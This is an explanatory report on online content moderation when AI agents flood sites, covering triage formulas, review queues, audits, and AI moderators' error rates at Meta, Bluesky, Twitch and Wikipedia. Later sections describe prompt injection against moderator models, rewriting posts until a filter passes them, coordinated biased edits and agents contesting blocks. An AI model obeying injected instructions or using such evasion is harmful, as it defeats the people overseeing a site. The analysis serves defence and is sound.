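Charging operators is most justified when they get the benefit. OpenAI's agents used DseWiki for their own tasks, and the wiki's moderator spent tens of hours cleaning up. OpenAI could reasonably have paid for that time or supplied tools to remove the pages.

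Security reports are harder to price because they can protect everyone who uses the software. A charge could reduce the number of reports and leave more flaws in curl. Companies that rely on curl benefit from the reports but have little reason to pay if someone else will. During the July pause, paying customers still received support, and no new company signed up for it. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried, though some may have expected the maintainers to handle any emergency for free.

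Entry rules can also require senders to do some work. curl's disclosure policy asks reporters to explain problems briefly in their own words and not to paste long AI explanations. A tested fix would save the maintainers more time, but Stenberg (2026) notes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that reports rarely include one. As AI gets better at writing fixes, requiring them will discourage fewer people from sending reports, but it could still shorten each review.

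Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales has asked AI companies to pay their fair share of the server costs their requests cause. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports that Wikipedia has signed agreements with several large technology companies and begun to block those that behave badly. The money can pay for servers and staff, but volunteers would still check edits in their spare time.

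## Can triage make a small number of reviews count?

Even with limits on posting, a site can receive more than its reviewers can check. Triage means choosing which items people review, and in what order. It doesn't raise the number of reviews, but it can make each one prevent more harm. A site makes three decisions about every item:

- what software does with it immediately, such as publishing or removing it
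- whether it enters the queue for human review
- when a reviewer gets to it

These decisions are separate. A forum can publish a doubtful post and still queue it, or hide it until someone has looked.

Many volunteers hardly rank their queue. Of the 106 Reddit moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey who used the queue, 56 worked through it in sequence at least some of the time. Some took the oldest items first because they thought this was fairer. The order matters little when moderators empty the queue every evening, but it determines which harmful content stays up when they never reach most of it.

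### Harm prevented per minute

The basic rule is to review first the item where a minute of work prevents the most expected harm:

priority = p × s × v/m

Here p is the probability that the item breaks the rules, s is the harm each view causes if the item does break them, v is the number of future views a review would prevent, and m is the number of minutes the review takes. Facebook used a similar measure called "review value", which Makhijani and colleagues describe as the rate of bad experiences prevented relative to the cost and effort of the review.

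Suppose one post is 90% likely to be abusive, will get 100 more views and takes a minute to check. Another is only 10% likely to be abusive, but will get 5,000 more views and takes two minutes to check. If both would do equal harm per view, reviewers can rank them by multiplying the probability of abuse by the expected views and dividing by the minutes needed. The first post scores 90 and the second 250, so the second should be checked first. If the second took ten minutes to check, its score would fall to 50 and it should wait.

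Working down such a list prevents the most expected harm for a fixed amount of review time, as long as the estimates are right and no single review takes up much of that time. The site has to keep recalculating the order, because reviewing a post prevents little harm once it has had most of its views.

The formula applies to posts that stay visible while they wait for review. If software has already hidden a post, a review can only reverse a wrongful removal, so p becomes the probability that the post is legitimate. When the filter is nearly certain that a post breaks the rules, p is small, and the site should spend little time reviewing it.

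The rule also requires meaningful probabilities. Of the posts a filter scores at 70%, about 70% should break the rules. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of AI moderators, found that a simple adjustment, temperature scaling, made every model's probabilities more accurate without changing any verdict. But human review helped most when a model was less confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones. The best model also depended on how common harmful content was, so a filter that works well when such content is rare may be a poor choice when it surges.

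### Facebook's QUEST simulator

In 2021 Facebook's engineers described QUEST, a program that simulated the company's human review system one event at a time. It used records of when items arrived, how long reviews took, how views grew, and when reviewers logged in and out. Each queue held similar items, such as suspected hate speech from one region. Reviewers could only work on queues that matched their skills, such as languages, and a free reviewer received the highest-priority item from one of those queues.

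Facebook used the QUEST simulation to test changes before making them. Trying a change on only some reviewers would have been unreliable, because reviewers worked on several queues, so the effects would have spread. In one example, planners considered moving a queue from reviewers in India and the Philippines to a team in Texas. The simulation showed that the move would leave the Texas team almost no spare time and make average turnaround seven times as long.

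The engineers also compared ways to share reviewers among three groups of queues, A, B and C, where most of the valuable reviews were in A and C. One method always finished A before B, and B before C. The other picked from A and C 60% of the time and from B 40% of the time. The strict order achieved more when reviewers were scarce, because the reviewers spent most of their time on A. With more reviewers, the 60/40 split did better because it reached C sooner. Facebook obscured the numbers on its graphs, so they show the direction of these effects but not their size.

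### Letting the queue affect the decision

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, worked out how software could make all three triage decisions when reviewers are scarce. In their model, a classifier sorts posts into types by visible features. With enough data, it can learn how harmful each type is on average, but posts of the same type differ, and only a human review shows whether a particular post is harmful.

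Their method, BACID, treats each new post as follows:

1. **Classification.** It keeps the post if posts of that type do no harm on average, and removes it otherwise.
2. **Admission.** It estimates the loss if nobody reviews the post, by multiplying the expected cost per minute of a wrong automatic decision by the number of minutes the post would stay visible. It then multiplies this loss by a fixed weight, and queues the post if the result is at least the number of posts of that type already waiting.
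3. **Scheduling.** A free reviewer gets the oldest post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how quickly people can review that type.

Suppose there are two types of post, and both stay visible for 5,000 minutes. The method sets the weight at 1/√(2 × 5,000), or 0.01. If a wrong decision about one type causes an average loss of 0.2 a minute, the expected loss is 1,000 and the weighted loss is 10. New posts of that type join the queue as long as no more than ten are waiting. If the average loss for the other type is 0.05 a minute, its posts join only when no more than two are waiting. Posts that would do little harm therefore get a review only in quiet periods.

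According to the paper, sites usually queue every post whose score falls in a fixed range. Such fixed thresholds queue too many posts in busy periods and too few in quiet ones. Suppose a post arrives every minute and the only reviewer finishes one every two minutes. Queuing nothing would leave the reviewer idle, but queuing everything would add about 30 posts an hour to the backlog, until reviews came too late to matter.

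Lykouris and Weng simulated a site whose staff alternated between nine reviewers and two. BACID came close to the ideal result and did much better than five policies that ignored how many posts were waiting, including one that adjusted to the known arrival rates and staffing.

The main guarantee limits BACID's average loss relative to an idealised system in which every queued post is reviewed without delay. This limit grows with the square root of the longest time a post stays visible. If posts stay up 100 times as long, the limit rises about tenfold, whereas the loss from queuing everything or nothing can rise a hundredfold.

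The proof assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that a post does harm at a constant rate for a known time, although real posts get most of their views early. Arrivals and staffing may vary, but the mix of harmful and harmless posts within each type must stay the same. AI agents could break this assumption by making harmful posts look like a type that used to be harmless.

### Learning only from reviewed items

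The classifier learns only from posts that people review, so a poor choice of posts can prevent it from learning what is harmful. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts stay visible for much longer, so their queue is always longer and reviewers always take from it. With near certainty, nobody ever reviews a video, so the classifier never learns that videos are usually harmful and keeps publishing them.

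Their solution is to reserve one place at the front of the queue for a post of a type the classifier is unsure about. In a simulation of a similar case, this was enough for the classifier to learn that most videos were harmful. But a type with many past reviews no longer qualifies for the reserved place, even if agents have since changed what posts of that type contain.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied the same problem for a language model that answers questions and can pass them to human experts. Their method sends a question to an expert when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for a review, including the extra delay for later questions. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for a review when the queue is empty. The method then sends experts any question the model has less than a 90% chance of answering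 correctly. If a long queue raises the review penalty to 4, the threshold falls to 60%.

When the system accepts an answer, no expert checks it, so an initial estimate of the model's accuracy that is too high may never be corrected. The method therefore starts with low estimates and raises them as experts confirm the model's answers. In tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue for expert review made no difference when experts could keep up, but it was essential when they couldn't. The experts in these tests were assumed to be always right.

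### Where to set the filter

Many sites use a filter to keep apparently safe items out of the review queue. In the triage system that Lee and colleagues analysed, a classifier gives each item a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and items that score below a threshold stay online without review. Raising the threshold lets more violations through but reduces the number of reviewers needed. It also changes the mix of items in the queue, so the effect on waiting costs is harder to predict.

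One of their simulations had 10,000 toxic and 40,000 harmless items arriving in each period. A reviewer could handle 50 toxic or 200 harmless items per period, so reviewing everything would take 400 people. Suppose a threshold keeps half the harmless items and 5% of the toxic ones out of review. The site needs 290 reviewers but misses 500 toxic items. If a reviewer costs 800 and a missed toxic item costs 20, the site saves 88,000 on staff and loses 10,000 from missed items. If a missed item costs 200, the site loses 100,000 and would do better without this filter. The full method also counts the harm done while items wait and the cost of the classifier's errors on items in the queue.

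Companies usually choose the threshold by accuracy alone. For example, they may require that 95% of the items the filter keeps out of the queue are safe, and then filter out as many safe items as they can. Lee and colleagues tried requirements from 93% to 97% and found that total costs varied by roughly 10% to 150%. The data were artificial, but the problem is likely to be general because an accuracy target doesn't include the cost of reviewers or delays.

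For the same reason, the most accurate classifier is not always the best for triage. In tests with real online comments, classifiers of similar accuracy differed by up to 15–20% in their estimated queueing costs. Mistakes about items that are urgent or slow to review raise those costs more than other mistakes do.

A volunteer site that can't hire more people when its filter passes too many items to moderators can raise the filter's threshold until the remaining items fit the time its moderators have.

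### What a ranking can gain

Suppose a site receives 10,000 actions a day, 200 of them harmful, and its moderators can review 600. Assume for simplicity that they recognise every harmful action they see.

| How moderators choose the 600 | Harmful actions found | Harmful actions missed | Reviews that find harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12 | 188 | 2% |
| By a ranking with 70% of the harmful actions in its top 600 | 140 | 60 | 23% |
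| By the same ranking after agents change their style, when the share falls to 30% | 60 | 140 | 10% |

With the same effort, moderators find almost 12 times as much harm using the good ranking as they do reviewing at random, and still five times as much using the weakened one. But to find the 80 harmful actions that the weakened ranking no longer catches, they would have to check about 5,400 more actions at random.

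Classifiers can rank some kinds of harm this well. Tonneau and colleagues found that the 3.2% of tweets their classifiers scored highest contained about half of all hateful tweets. The same classifiers were too unreliable to remove tweets without human review. Many high-scoring tweets were rude but didn't attack a protected group.

On a large network, though, even the top few percent can be too much to read. The researchers studied a day on which users posted 375 million tweets. Reviewing 3.2% of them would mean reading 12 million tweets, a day's work for about 4,200 people at ten seconds each. The researchers simulated moderators who started with the tweets that scored highest on predicted hate and early engagement. With the staff Twitter reported, this prevented an average of 24.5% of users' exposure to hate across six languages. About 1,000 moderators greatly reduced exposure in German,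 but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Twitter could therefore have afforded much more review, but a volunteer forum has no such budget.

### Harm that a ranking misses

Ranking actions one by one works badly when the harm is spread over many of them. Suppose an agent makes 400 small edits to a wiki, each making the same company sound slightly better. Every edit would score low, and a moderator who opened one would probably approve it. The votes on Digg and the emails from iLands posed the same problem because no single vote or email looked harmful.

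New kinds of abuse can also score low, because a classifier learns from past violations. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators reviewed posts from the social network Bluesky and found harmful ones in a group called "near-moderated" posts, none of which Bluesky's moderation service had flagged. They also decided that several of the posts Bluesky had moderated were safe. The group's name suggests that its posts resembled moderated ones, so its share of harmful posts can't be applied to the whole network.

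Agents can also manipulate the order of review by filing reports. At Facebook, two reports of the same post at different times could create two separate review jobs. If a site could do 600 reviews a day and 500 accounts reported the same lawful post, reviewing each report separately would leave only 100 reviews for everything else. Merging reports of the same post solves this, but agents could instead report 500 different posts and word each report differently. Some Reddit moderators handle reports from people before items caught by filters, so they would review these false reports first. A site can reduce the damage by giving more weight to reports from members whose past reports were accurate, although a newcomer's genuine report would then wait longer.

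Triage can also ignore content. In Naito's design, submissions from verified people who stay within a set allowance go straight into the queue, and reviewers take them in order of entry. Anyone who exceeds the allowance faces an extra cost for each submission. Agents can't defeat this system by changing their style, but reviewers spend as much time on trivial submissions as on dangerous ones. The design also depends on identity checks, which could become backlogged too.

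### Random audits

Moderators can estimate what a ranking misses by checking a random sample of the items it ranked too low for review. If a share f of these items is harmful, the probability that at least one of n sampled items is harmful is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, n has to be about 3/f.

| Share of unreviewed items that are harmful | Audits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
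|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Measuring rare harm therefore requires checking many posts. Tonneau and colleagues found that only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, so a random sample would need about 1,030 tweets to be likely to contain even one. Using 30,000 random tweets for each language, they estimated that 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months later, which no study of removed tweets could have shown. They also drew a second sample that gave tweets with more engagement a higher chance of selection. Site administrators can do the same if they care more about how often people view the harmful posts they miss than about how many they miss.

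Audits are especially useful when removals fall, because the removal log looks the same whether there is less harm or the ranking has weakened. In the example, moderators used to find 140 harmful actions a day and now find 60. If the ranking still catches 70% of the harm, there are now only about 86 harmful actions a day, and the 26 it misses make up 0.3% of the unreviewed items. If the ranking now catches only 30%, it misses 140, or 1.5% of the unreviewed items.

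In 300 audits, moderators should find about one harmful action if harm has really fallen, and four or five if the ranking has failed. If they treat three or more harmful actions as a sign that the ranking has failed, they will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time and detect a failure about 82% of the time.

Using 60 of the 600 daily reviews for audits would provide this answer in five days. As long as the ranking worked well, moderators would miss at most about 14 more harmful actions a day, and probably fewer, because the audits would replace the lowest-ranked reviews. That is a reasonable loss to accept in order to notice a failure that lets 80 more harmful actions through every day.

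### Reviewing accounts and clusters

Auditing single edits won't reveal an agent that has made 400 slightly biased ones, so moderators have to look at everything the account has done. A site can rank whole accounts by the same rule, dividing the total expected harm of an account's actions by the time needed to check them together. If each of the 400 edits has an expected harm of 0.5 and a moderator can see the pattern in 20 minutes, reviewing the account prevents 10 units of harm a minute. Checking the edits one at a time, at a minute each, would prevent at most 0.5 units a minute.

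Some Reddit moderators already work like this. One advised newcomers to "check for patterns and clumps of alarms" in the queue and deal with those first. Others, when they find a violation, check the user's history to see whether it was part of a pattern.

Checking the history of every account caught can make up for a weak ranking. Suppose the 200 harmful actions in the example come from 20 accounts that made ten each, and the weakened ranking catches each action with a probability of 30%. The chance of catching at least one of an account's ten actions is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. By checking the histories of the accounts they catch, moderators would find about 194 of the 200 harmful actions, instead of 60. They would have to read about 134 more actions, plus any harmless ones by the same accounts.

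If 200 accounts take one harmful action each, moderators can't learn anything more from the accounts' individual histories. They then have to look for clusters of accounts that share something, such as a link, the time they joined, or a cloud provider, as on DseWiki. Careful operators will leave fewer such signs.

Acting on a whole cluster also multiplies the damage from a mistake, since honest people may share an address with a spammer. Moderators can check a random sample before they remove everything. If all 20 posts sampled from a cluster of 400 are spam, they can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the cluster is spam. That still leaves up to 56 posts that could be honest, so hiding the cluster is safer than deleting it until people have had a chance to appeal.

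## Can AI moderators make up for too few people?

Triage makes better use of a fixed number of reviews. An AI moderator, a program that judges posts itself, can also increase that number. If posts double overnight, a site can run a second copy of the program the same day, while finding and training new volunteers takes months.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports tests of AI models on Bluesky posts. Gemma 4, which anyone can download and run, judged about 49 posts a minute, including their images, while applying Bluesky's full policy. At that rate, it could judge about 70,000 posts a day, which would take about 24 people working eight-hour shifts at ten seconds a post. Running Google's Gemini 3.5 on all 4,000 test posts cost up to $49, or 1.2 cents a post. At ten seconds a post, a moderator paid $20 an hour costs 5.6 cents a post.

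At 1.2 cents a post, a forum with 1,500 posts a day would pay about $18 a day. A company could easily afford that, but it is a lot for a volunteer whose forum earns nothing. The cost also rises with the number of posts, so checking the 2.2 million comments that Moltbook received on its busiest day would have cost about $27,000.

### Classifiers and written policies

Older AI moderators are classifiers that learn fixed categories, such as "toxic", from examples that people have labelled. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* that if a site changes its rules, someone may have to label new examples and retrain the classifier. A language model can instead receive the rules as text along with each post. If the railway wiki banned unreferenced opening dates, its administrator could add a sentence to the model's instructions that evening.

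Bluesky's moderation policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's about 26,000, more than most moderators could keep in mind while judging a post. A model given every rule may not use them all. When the Bluesky researchers asked Gemma 4 to justify its decisions on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, it cited only half of the 177 rules. Some of the others may not have applied to any of the posts.

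### ClueBot NG

Wikipedia has successfully used an older kind of AI moderator since 2010. ClueBot NG, a bot that volunteers run on the English edition, scores new edits and undoes likely vandalism within seconds. It learned from edits that people had labelled as vandalism or not.

The bot's operators first choose the largest share of good edits they are willing to let it undo by mistake. They then test it on labelled edits and set the score needed for a revert so that mistakes stay below that share. According to its page on Wikipedia, the bot caught about 55% of vandalism when they allowed mistakes on 0.25% of good edits. They later lowered the limit to 0.1%, and the catch rate fell to about 40%.

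ClueBot NG leaves more than half of the vandalism to people, but it saves them a lot of time. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), Geiger and Halfaker compared periods when the bot was working with periods when it was down. Without it, bad edits stayed up for almost twice as long, though people eventually undid them.

The bot suits Wikipedia partly because anyone can easily undo its mistakes by restoring an edit from the page's history. It looks for crude damage like the vandalism it was trained on, which has little in common with a polite paragraph containing an invented reference.

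### Rare violations and false positives

The operators' caution makes sense because most edits are good, so even a small error rate affects many people. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 1% are violations, and its detector catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

- 10,000 actions are violations, and the detector removes 9,500 of them.
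- 990,000 actions are legitimate, and it removes 9,900 of them.

More than half of the removals are wrong, even though the detector classifies 99% of all actions correctly. If a fifth of the users affected by wrong removals appeal, human moderators have 1,980 cases to review each day. At three minutes per case, this takes 99 hours, or the daily work of about 12 full-time moderators.

That is still far less work than checking everything, which would take about 350 people for a million actions at ten seconds each. But the estimate of 12 assumes that only wronged users appeal. If a fifth of the people who broke the rules appeal too, the total rises to 3,880 cases. If AI agents made all the violations and contested every removal, as a few agents have already contested their own blocks, the total would be 11,480 cases, or 574 hours of work a day.

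The share of removals that are wrong depends heavily on how common violations are. On the railway wiki during the flood, 80 of the 320 daily edits are bad. The same detector would remove 76 of them and only two or three good ones, so about 97% of its removals would be right. AI moderators may therefore be most useful during a flood. But the detector would have to recognise false closing dates, which are much harder to spot than insults.

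### Twitch's AutoMod

The hypothetical detector is better than some in use. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, Twitch's word filter. The researchers created their own streaming accounts, isolated from real viewers, sent more than 107,000 comments from four existing datasets to the chats, and recorded which comments AutoMod blocked.

Twitch's AutoMod let through up to 94% of hateful messages on some datasets. When the researchers added slurs to these messages, AutoMod removed all of them, so it was evidently relying on slurs to recognise hate. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless examples that used sensitive words to teach or support a group, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses.

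Both percentages are the worst results, not averages. The harmless examples all contained sensitive words, so the audit does not show that AutoMod blocks most ordinary chat. However, it shows that an AI agent could easily avoid such a filter by expressing the same hatred without slurs.

### Tests of language-model moderators

Language models should do better than AutoMod when the meaning of a message matters more than its words. Some of the newest tests of AI moderators, published in September 2026, used four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts: a random sample, posts that Bluesky had moderated, similar posts that it had not moderated, and posts from verified organisations. Two researchers labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements.

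In the random sample, 2.7% of posts were harmful. Bluesky's own system, which combines software with human moderators, found 12% of these and flagged no safe posts. Gemini 3.5 found 67%, but only 55% of the posts it flagged were harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found 58%, but only 31% of the posts it flagged were harmful. That means Gemini wrongly flagged about 1.5% of safe posts and GPT about 3.6%, compared with 1% for the hypothetical detector.

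The table shows what would happen on the site with a million actions a day if each system kept its accuracy and removed everything it flagged.

| Detector | Violations removed | Violations missed | Legitimate items removed | Appeals if a fifth of wronged users object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 9,500 | 500 | 9,900 | 1,980 |
| ClueBot NG, 0.1% limit | 4,000 | 6,000 | 990 | 198 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 6,700 | 3,300 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
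| Gemma 4 | 6,700 | 3,300 | 25,400 | 5,100 |
| GPT-5.6 | 5,800 | 4,200 | 35,400 | 7,100 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1,200 | 8,800 | Almost none | Almost none |

ClueBot NG looks for vandalism on Wikipedia and the others judged posts on Bluesky, so the table is not a ranking. The catch rates are also imprecise because the random sample had only about 27 harmful posts. Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from just under 50% to about 80%.

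Language models appear to perform much better on posts that resemble known violations. Human annotators judged 34.6% of the unmoderated posts of this kind harmful, and the four main models found 84% to 88% of those harmful posts. None flagged a post from a verified organisation. A site that tested a moderator only on such clear-cut posts would wrongly conclude that it produces no false positives.

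The wording of the policy also made a large difference. Models flagged far too many posts when given only the names and short descriptions of the forbidden categories. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flagged posts. Giving models past decisions instead of rules worked almost as well for Gemini 3.5, but took about three times as much time and money. Models built for safety don't necessarily moderate forums well. Llama Guard, which was built to check chatbots' conversations for safety, did much worse than the general model it was based on.

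A site can have people review the posts a model flags instead of letting the model remove them. Gemini would flag about 21,700 of the million actions. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take eight people instead of 350. The reviewers could clear legitimate posts before anyone had to appeal, but they would still never see the third of violations that Gemini missed.

Another approach is to automate only the decisions a model is confident about. Mazzoni and Failla tested this with Jev and Laya, two models that take written rules or past cases and return a choice with a probability instead of free text. On five sets of posts, Jev matched or beat specialised systems in several tests. Its confidence helped identify which decisions people should check in several settings, but did not always match how often it was right. Laya's confidence was less useful for finding its errors. A site would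 therefore need to measure how well a model's confidence predicts its accuracy on the site's own posts before relying on that confidence.

### Meta's replacement of human reviewers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is running the largest test of AI moderators so far. In March 2026 it announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for moderation (Meta, 2026). Language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, according to a June report in the *Financial Times* summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

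In Meta's early results, one AI system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas earlier ones covered about 80 languages. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says it compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and uses the system only if it consistently does better than current methods.

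Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees gave *The Guardian* a different account in November. They said the systems often misunderstand context, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay. It had also become harder for users to get such mistakes corrected. Some of the remaining teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and one employee who tried to contact certain teams found they no longer existed.

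Meta rejected the criticism. It told *The Guardian* that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and 90% of posts are in languages that the AI handles well. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people on these posts and 50% more on the others, it makes 13% fewer overall. Speakers of those other languages would see moderation get much worse while the average improved. Meta could settle this by publishing the results for each language.

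Meta's averages are the only figures comparing its systems' error rates with people's, but outsiders cannot check which posts Meta tested or who decided the right answers. Staff can describe failures that don't show up in an average, but a few anonymous interviews are not enough to show how common those failures are. Both sources may also be biased, because the employees may fear for their jobs and Meta has a reason to justify its savings.

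Meta considered having AI agents do much of its employees' work, according to an August Reuters investigation summarised in The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. The investigation is strong evidence about Meta's staffing plans because it drew on scores of internal documents and more than 20 interviews. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May but cancelled a second round planned for November. The agents had produced far more code without a matching increase in new features, and major technical and security incidents rose by 40%.

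Most of this concerned software development and offers little evidence of how well AI moderates. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* reports that the May cuts included people from integrity teams, which deal with abuse and disinformation. This fits what employees told *The Guardian*, but the number of moderation jobs lost is not public.

### Meta's published error rates

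Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten of all Meta's removals is wrong, and that these mistakes affect under 0.1% of all content. The second figure sounds much better because most posts are never removed. But with hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, even a very small share can be a huge number. If Meta wrongly removed 0.05% of 200 billion posts, that would be 100 million mistakes in three months.

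By the end of June 2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The earlier figures were "more than" 90% and 87%, so Facebook had changed little and Instagram may have improved. Because these figures combine the work of people, older software and newer models, they don't show how much the newer models contributed.

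Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains how the company gets these percentages. People label a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. This can reveal wrongful removals, but Meta has to sample posts that are still online to find violations it missed.

Averages over three months can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug at the end of 2025 that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period. A faulty program can repeat a mistake across a whole network before anyone notices, rather than only in the one queue a human moderator's mistake would affect.

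### Who should decide

*Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, July 2026) sets out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation. The EFF accepts that automated moderation is permanent and asks under what conditions companies should use AI. It acknowledges that software can spare moderators, who are often poorly paid, from viewing horrific material, and that models could become more precise.

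The second part of the series makes eight recommendations. Software should flag and rank content for human moderators, who should interpret context, handle sensitive cases and decide appeals promptly. Companies should audit their systems for bias, especially in languages with little training data. The EFF also wants lawmakers to avoid rules that would effectively force sites to automate.

Earlier automated systems give reason for concern about how AI moderators handle different languages. Leaked Meta documents reported that algorithms for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, which presumably means 77% of the posts they acted on, not 77% of all Arabic posts. Those algorithms are older than the language models Meta uses now, so the figure cannot be used to estimate current error rates, but it shows how badly a system can treat one group of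 users.

Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, are more hopeful. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they say they think better models could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages. But they warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they ask Meta to publish its test results.

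Digg founder Kevin Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian hoped that AI would take over moderators' "janitorial work" when they planned Digg's relaunch. The relaunched site closed within two months, partly because of automated accounts. Nobody has published figures on how well Digg's AI moderation worked or details of what it was allowed to do, so the closure does not show that AI can't do this work.

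Many volunteers want people to keep making the decisions, and Wikipedia's limits on unsupervised bots reflect this. Wikipedia's editors and AskHistorians' moderators have had to deal with a lot of AI-generated text, which gives them reason to doubt that more AI is the solution.

The disagreement is partly about how much moderation is routine. In the moderation logs described earlier, moderators disagreed with each other on about one case in seven. If software handled the other six, people in a community with 1,000 cases a day would decide about 143. The founders could fairly say this saves a lot of work, and the volunteers would still decide every contentious case. But the software would have to recognise which cases those are.

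The EFF's condition that people decide appeals is sound, but the site in the base-rate example would need about 12 full-time moderators for appeals alone. A company whose site has a million actions a day can pay them. A volunteer community could meet the condition only by choosing a detector that makes far fewer false accusations but misses more violations.

### Models that share mistakes

An AI moderator may miss another AI's errors because both learned from similar text. If many websites wrongly give 1962 as the year a branch line closed, an agent may add that date to the railway wiki, and a moderator model trained on the same websites may approve it. A human administrator could make the same mistake, but one who opens the reference would see that it gives 1964.

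Adding a second model helps only to the extent that it fails on different posts. If each model misses a share m of violations, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two AI models each miss a third of violations. If their errors are independent (correlation r = 0), 11% of violations get past both. At r = 0.5, 22% do, and at r = 1 the second model catches nothing the first missed. The second model may also wrongly flag more legitimate posts.

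The Bluesky researchers found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, which come from different companies, usually reached the same verdict. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, their agreement was 0.78, where 1 is complete agreement. This does not show that the models share errors, because two accurate models would also agree often. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules, which suggests some independence. It would be more useful to know how often both miss the same violation, preferably in AI-written text, which these tests did not examine separately.

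A site can reduce the problem by giving the moderator model evidence the author did not control. For example, it could open each reference, or look at how fast an account edits and where it connects from. The cloud service that DseWiki's agents shared was evidence of this kind.

Shared errors can also affect measurement. Meta has begun using AI to help estimate how much violating content remains on its sites, and expected its next reports to reflect this. In the following report, it credited language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views or content. If similar models removed posts and helped count what was left, some of the apparent decline could be posts missed at both stages. Samples labelled only by people would check this separately.

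### Text written to influence the moderator

A post can contain instructions for the model that moderates it, such as a hidden sentence telling the model to approve the post. This is called prompt injection. A person would find the sentence odd, but a language model receives both its rules and the post as text and may follow the instructions in the post instead of its rules.

Restricting what a model can do limits the damage from an attack. Jev and Laya can only return a permitted answer or a score, so a successful attack could produce a wrong verdict but could not make them delete accounts. Broader powers are riskier. Meta designed its AI support assistant to take actions for users, such as resetting passwords, and in June hackers exploited it to gain access to well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House account.

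An agent can get a harmful post past an AI moderator without hidden instructions if it can keep rewriting the post until it passes. Suppose the moderator catches 95% of harmful versions and the outcome for each version is independent. After 20 versions, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At Gemma 4's speed, checking 20 versions takes about 25 seconds.

Real rewrites are not independent, since some requests are harmful however an agent phrases them. A site can also block accounts after several rejected posts. But if the site uses a model that anyone can download, an attacker can test versions privately and submit only the one that passes. Keeping some rules secret makes such testing less reliable, but it also makes it harder for honest users to know what is allowed. Random human audits avoid this tradeoff because an attacker cannot tell which posts people will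 check.

### People who approve the AI's suggestion

Human appeals protect users only if reviewers are willing to overrule the software, and automation bias makes this less likely. Suppose reviewers wrongly side with the detector in 30% of the 1,980 daily appeals from wronged users. Nearly 600 wrong decisions a day would then stand, even though a person had reviewed each case.

Mitchell and colleagues also point to anchoring, reviewers' tendency to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before making their own. A simple remedy is to hide the AI's decision until the reviewer has made one. This would help most in appeals, where the software has already judged the post. Reviewing this way would take longer than clicking "approve", so it would use up some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

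Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses that make reviewers think, rotation between tasks to protect their attention, and work that maintains their skills. These measures are plausible, but an overloaded team may drop them first because skipping them shortens the queue that day.

Careless approvals could also weaken later models. According to heise online's summary, Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If those reviewers had approved the older system's mistakes, the new models could have learned to repeat them.

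### The work left for people

AI moderators reduce the number of routine decisions but leave several jobs that people must do:

- **Write the rules.** Someone has to decide what a community allows and update the exceptions when a model applies them badly.
- **Check the software.** People have to label test cases and random samples, and stop the system when a fault suddenly causes thousands of removals.
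- **Decide appeals and serious cases.** Meta still has people make the final decision on disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.
- **Investigate new attacks.** Someone has to notice that 400 harmless-looking edits serve one company, or that 200 accounts belong together.

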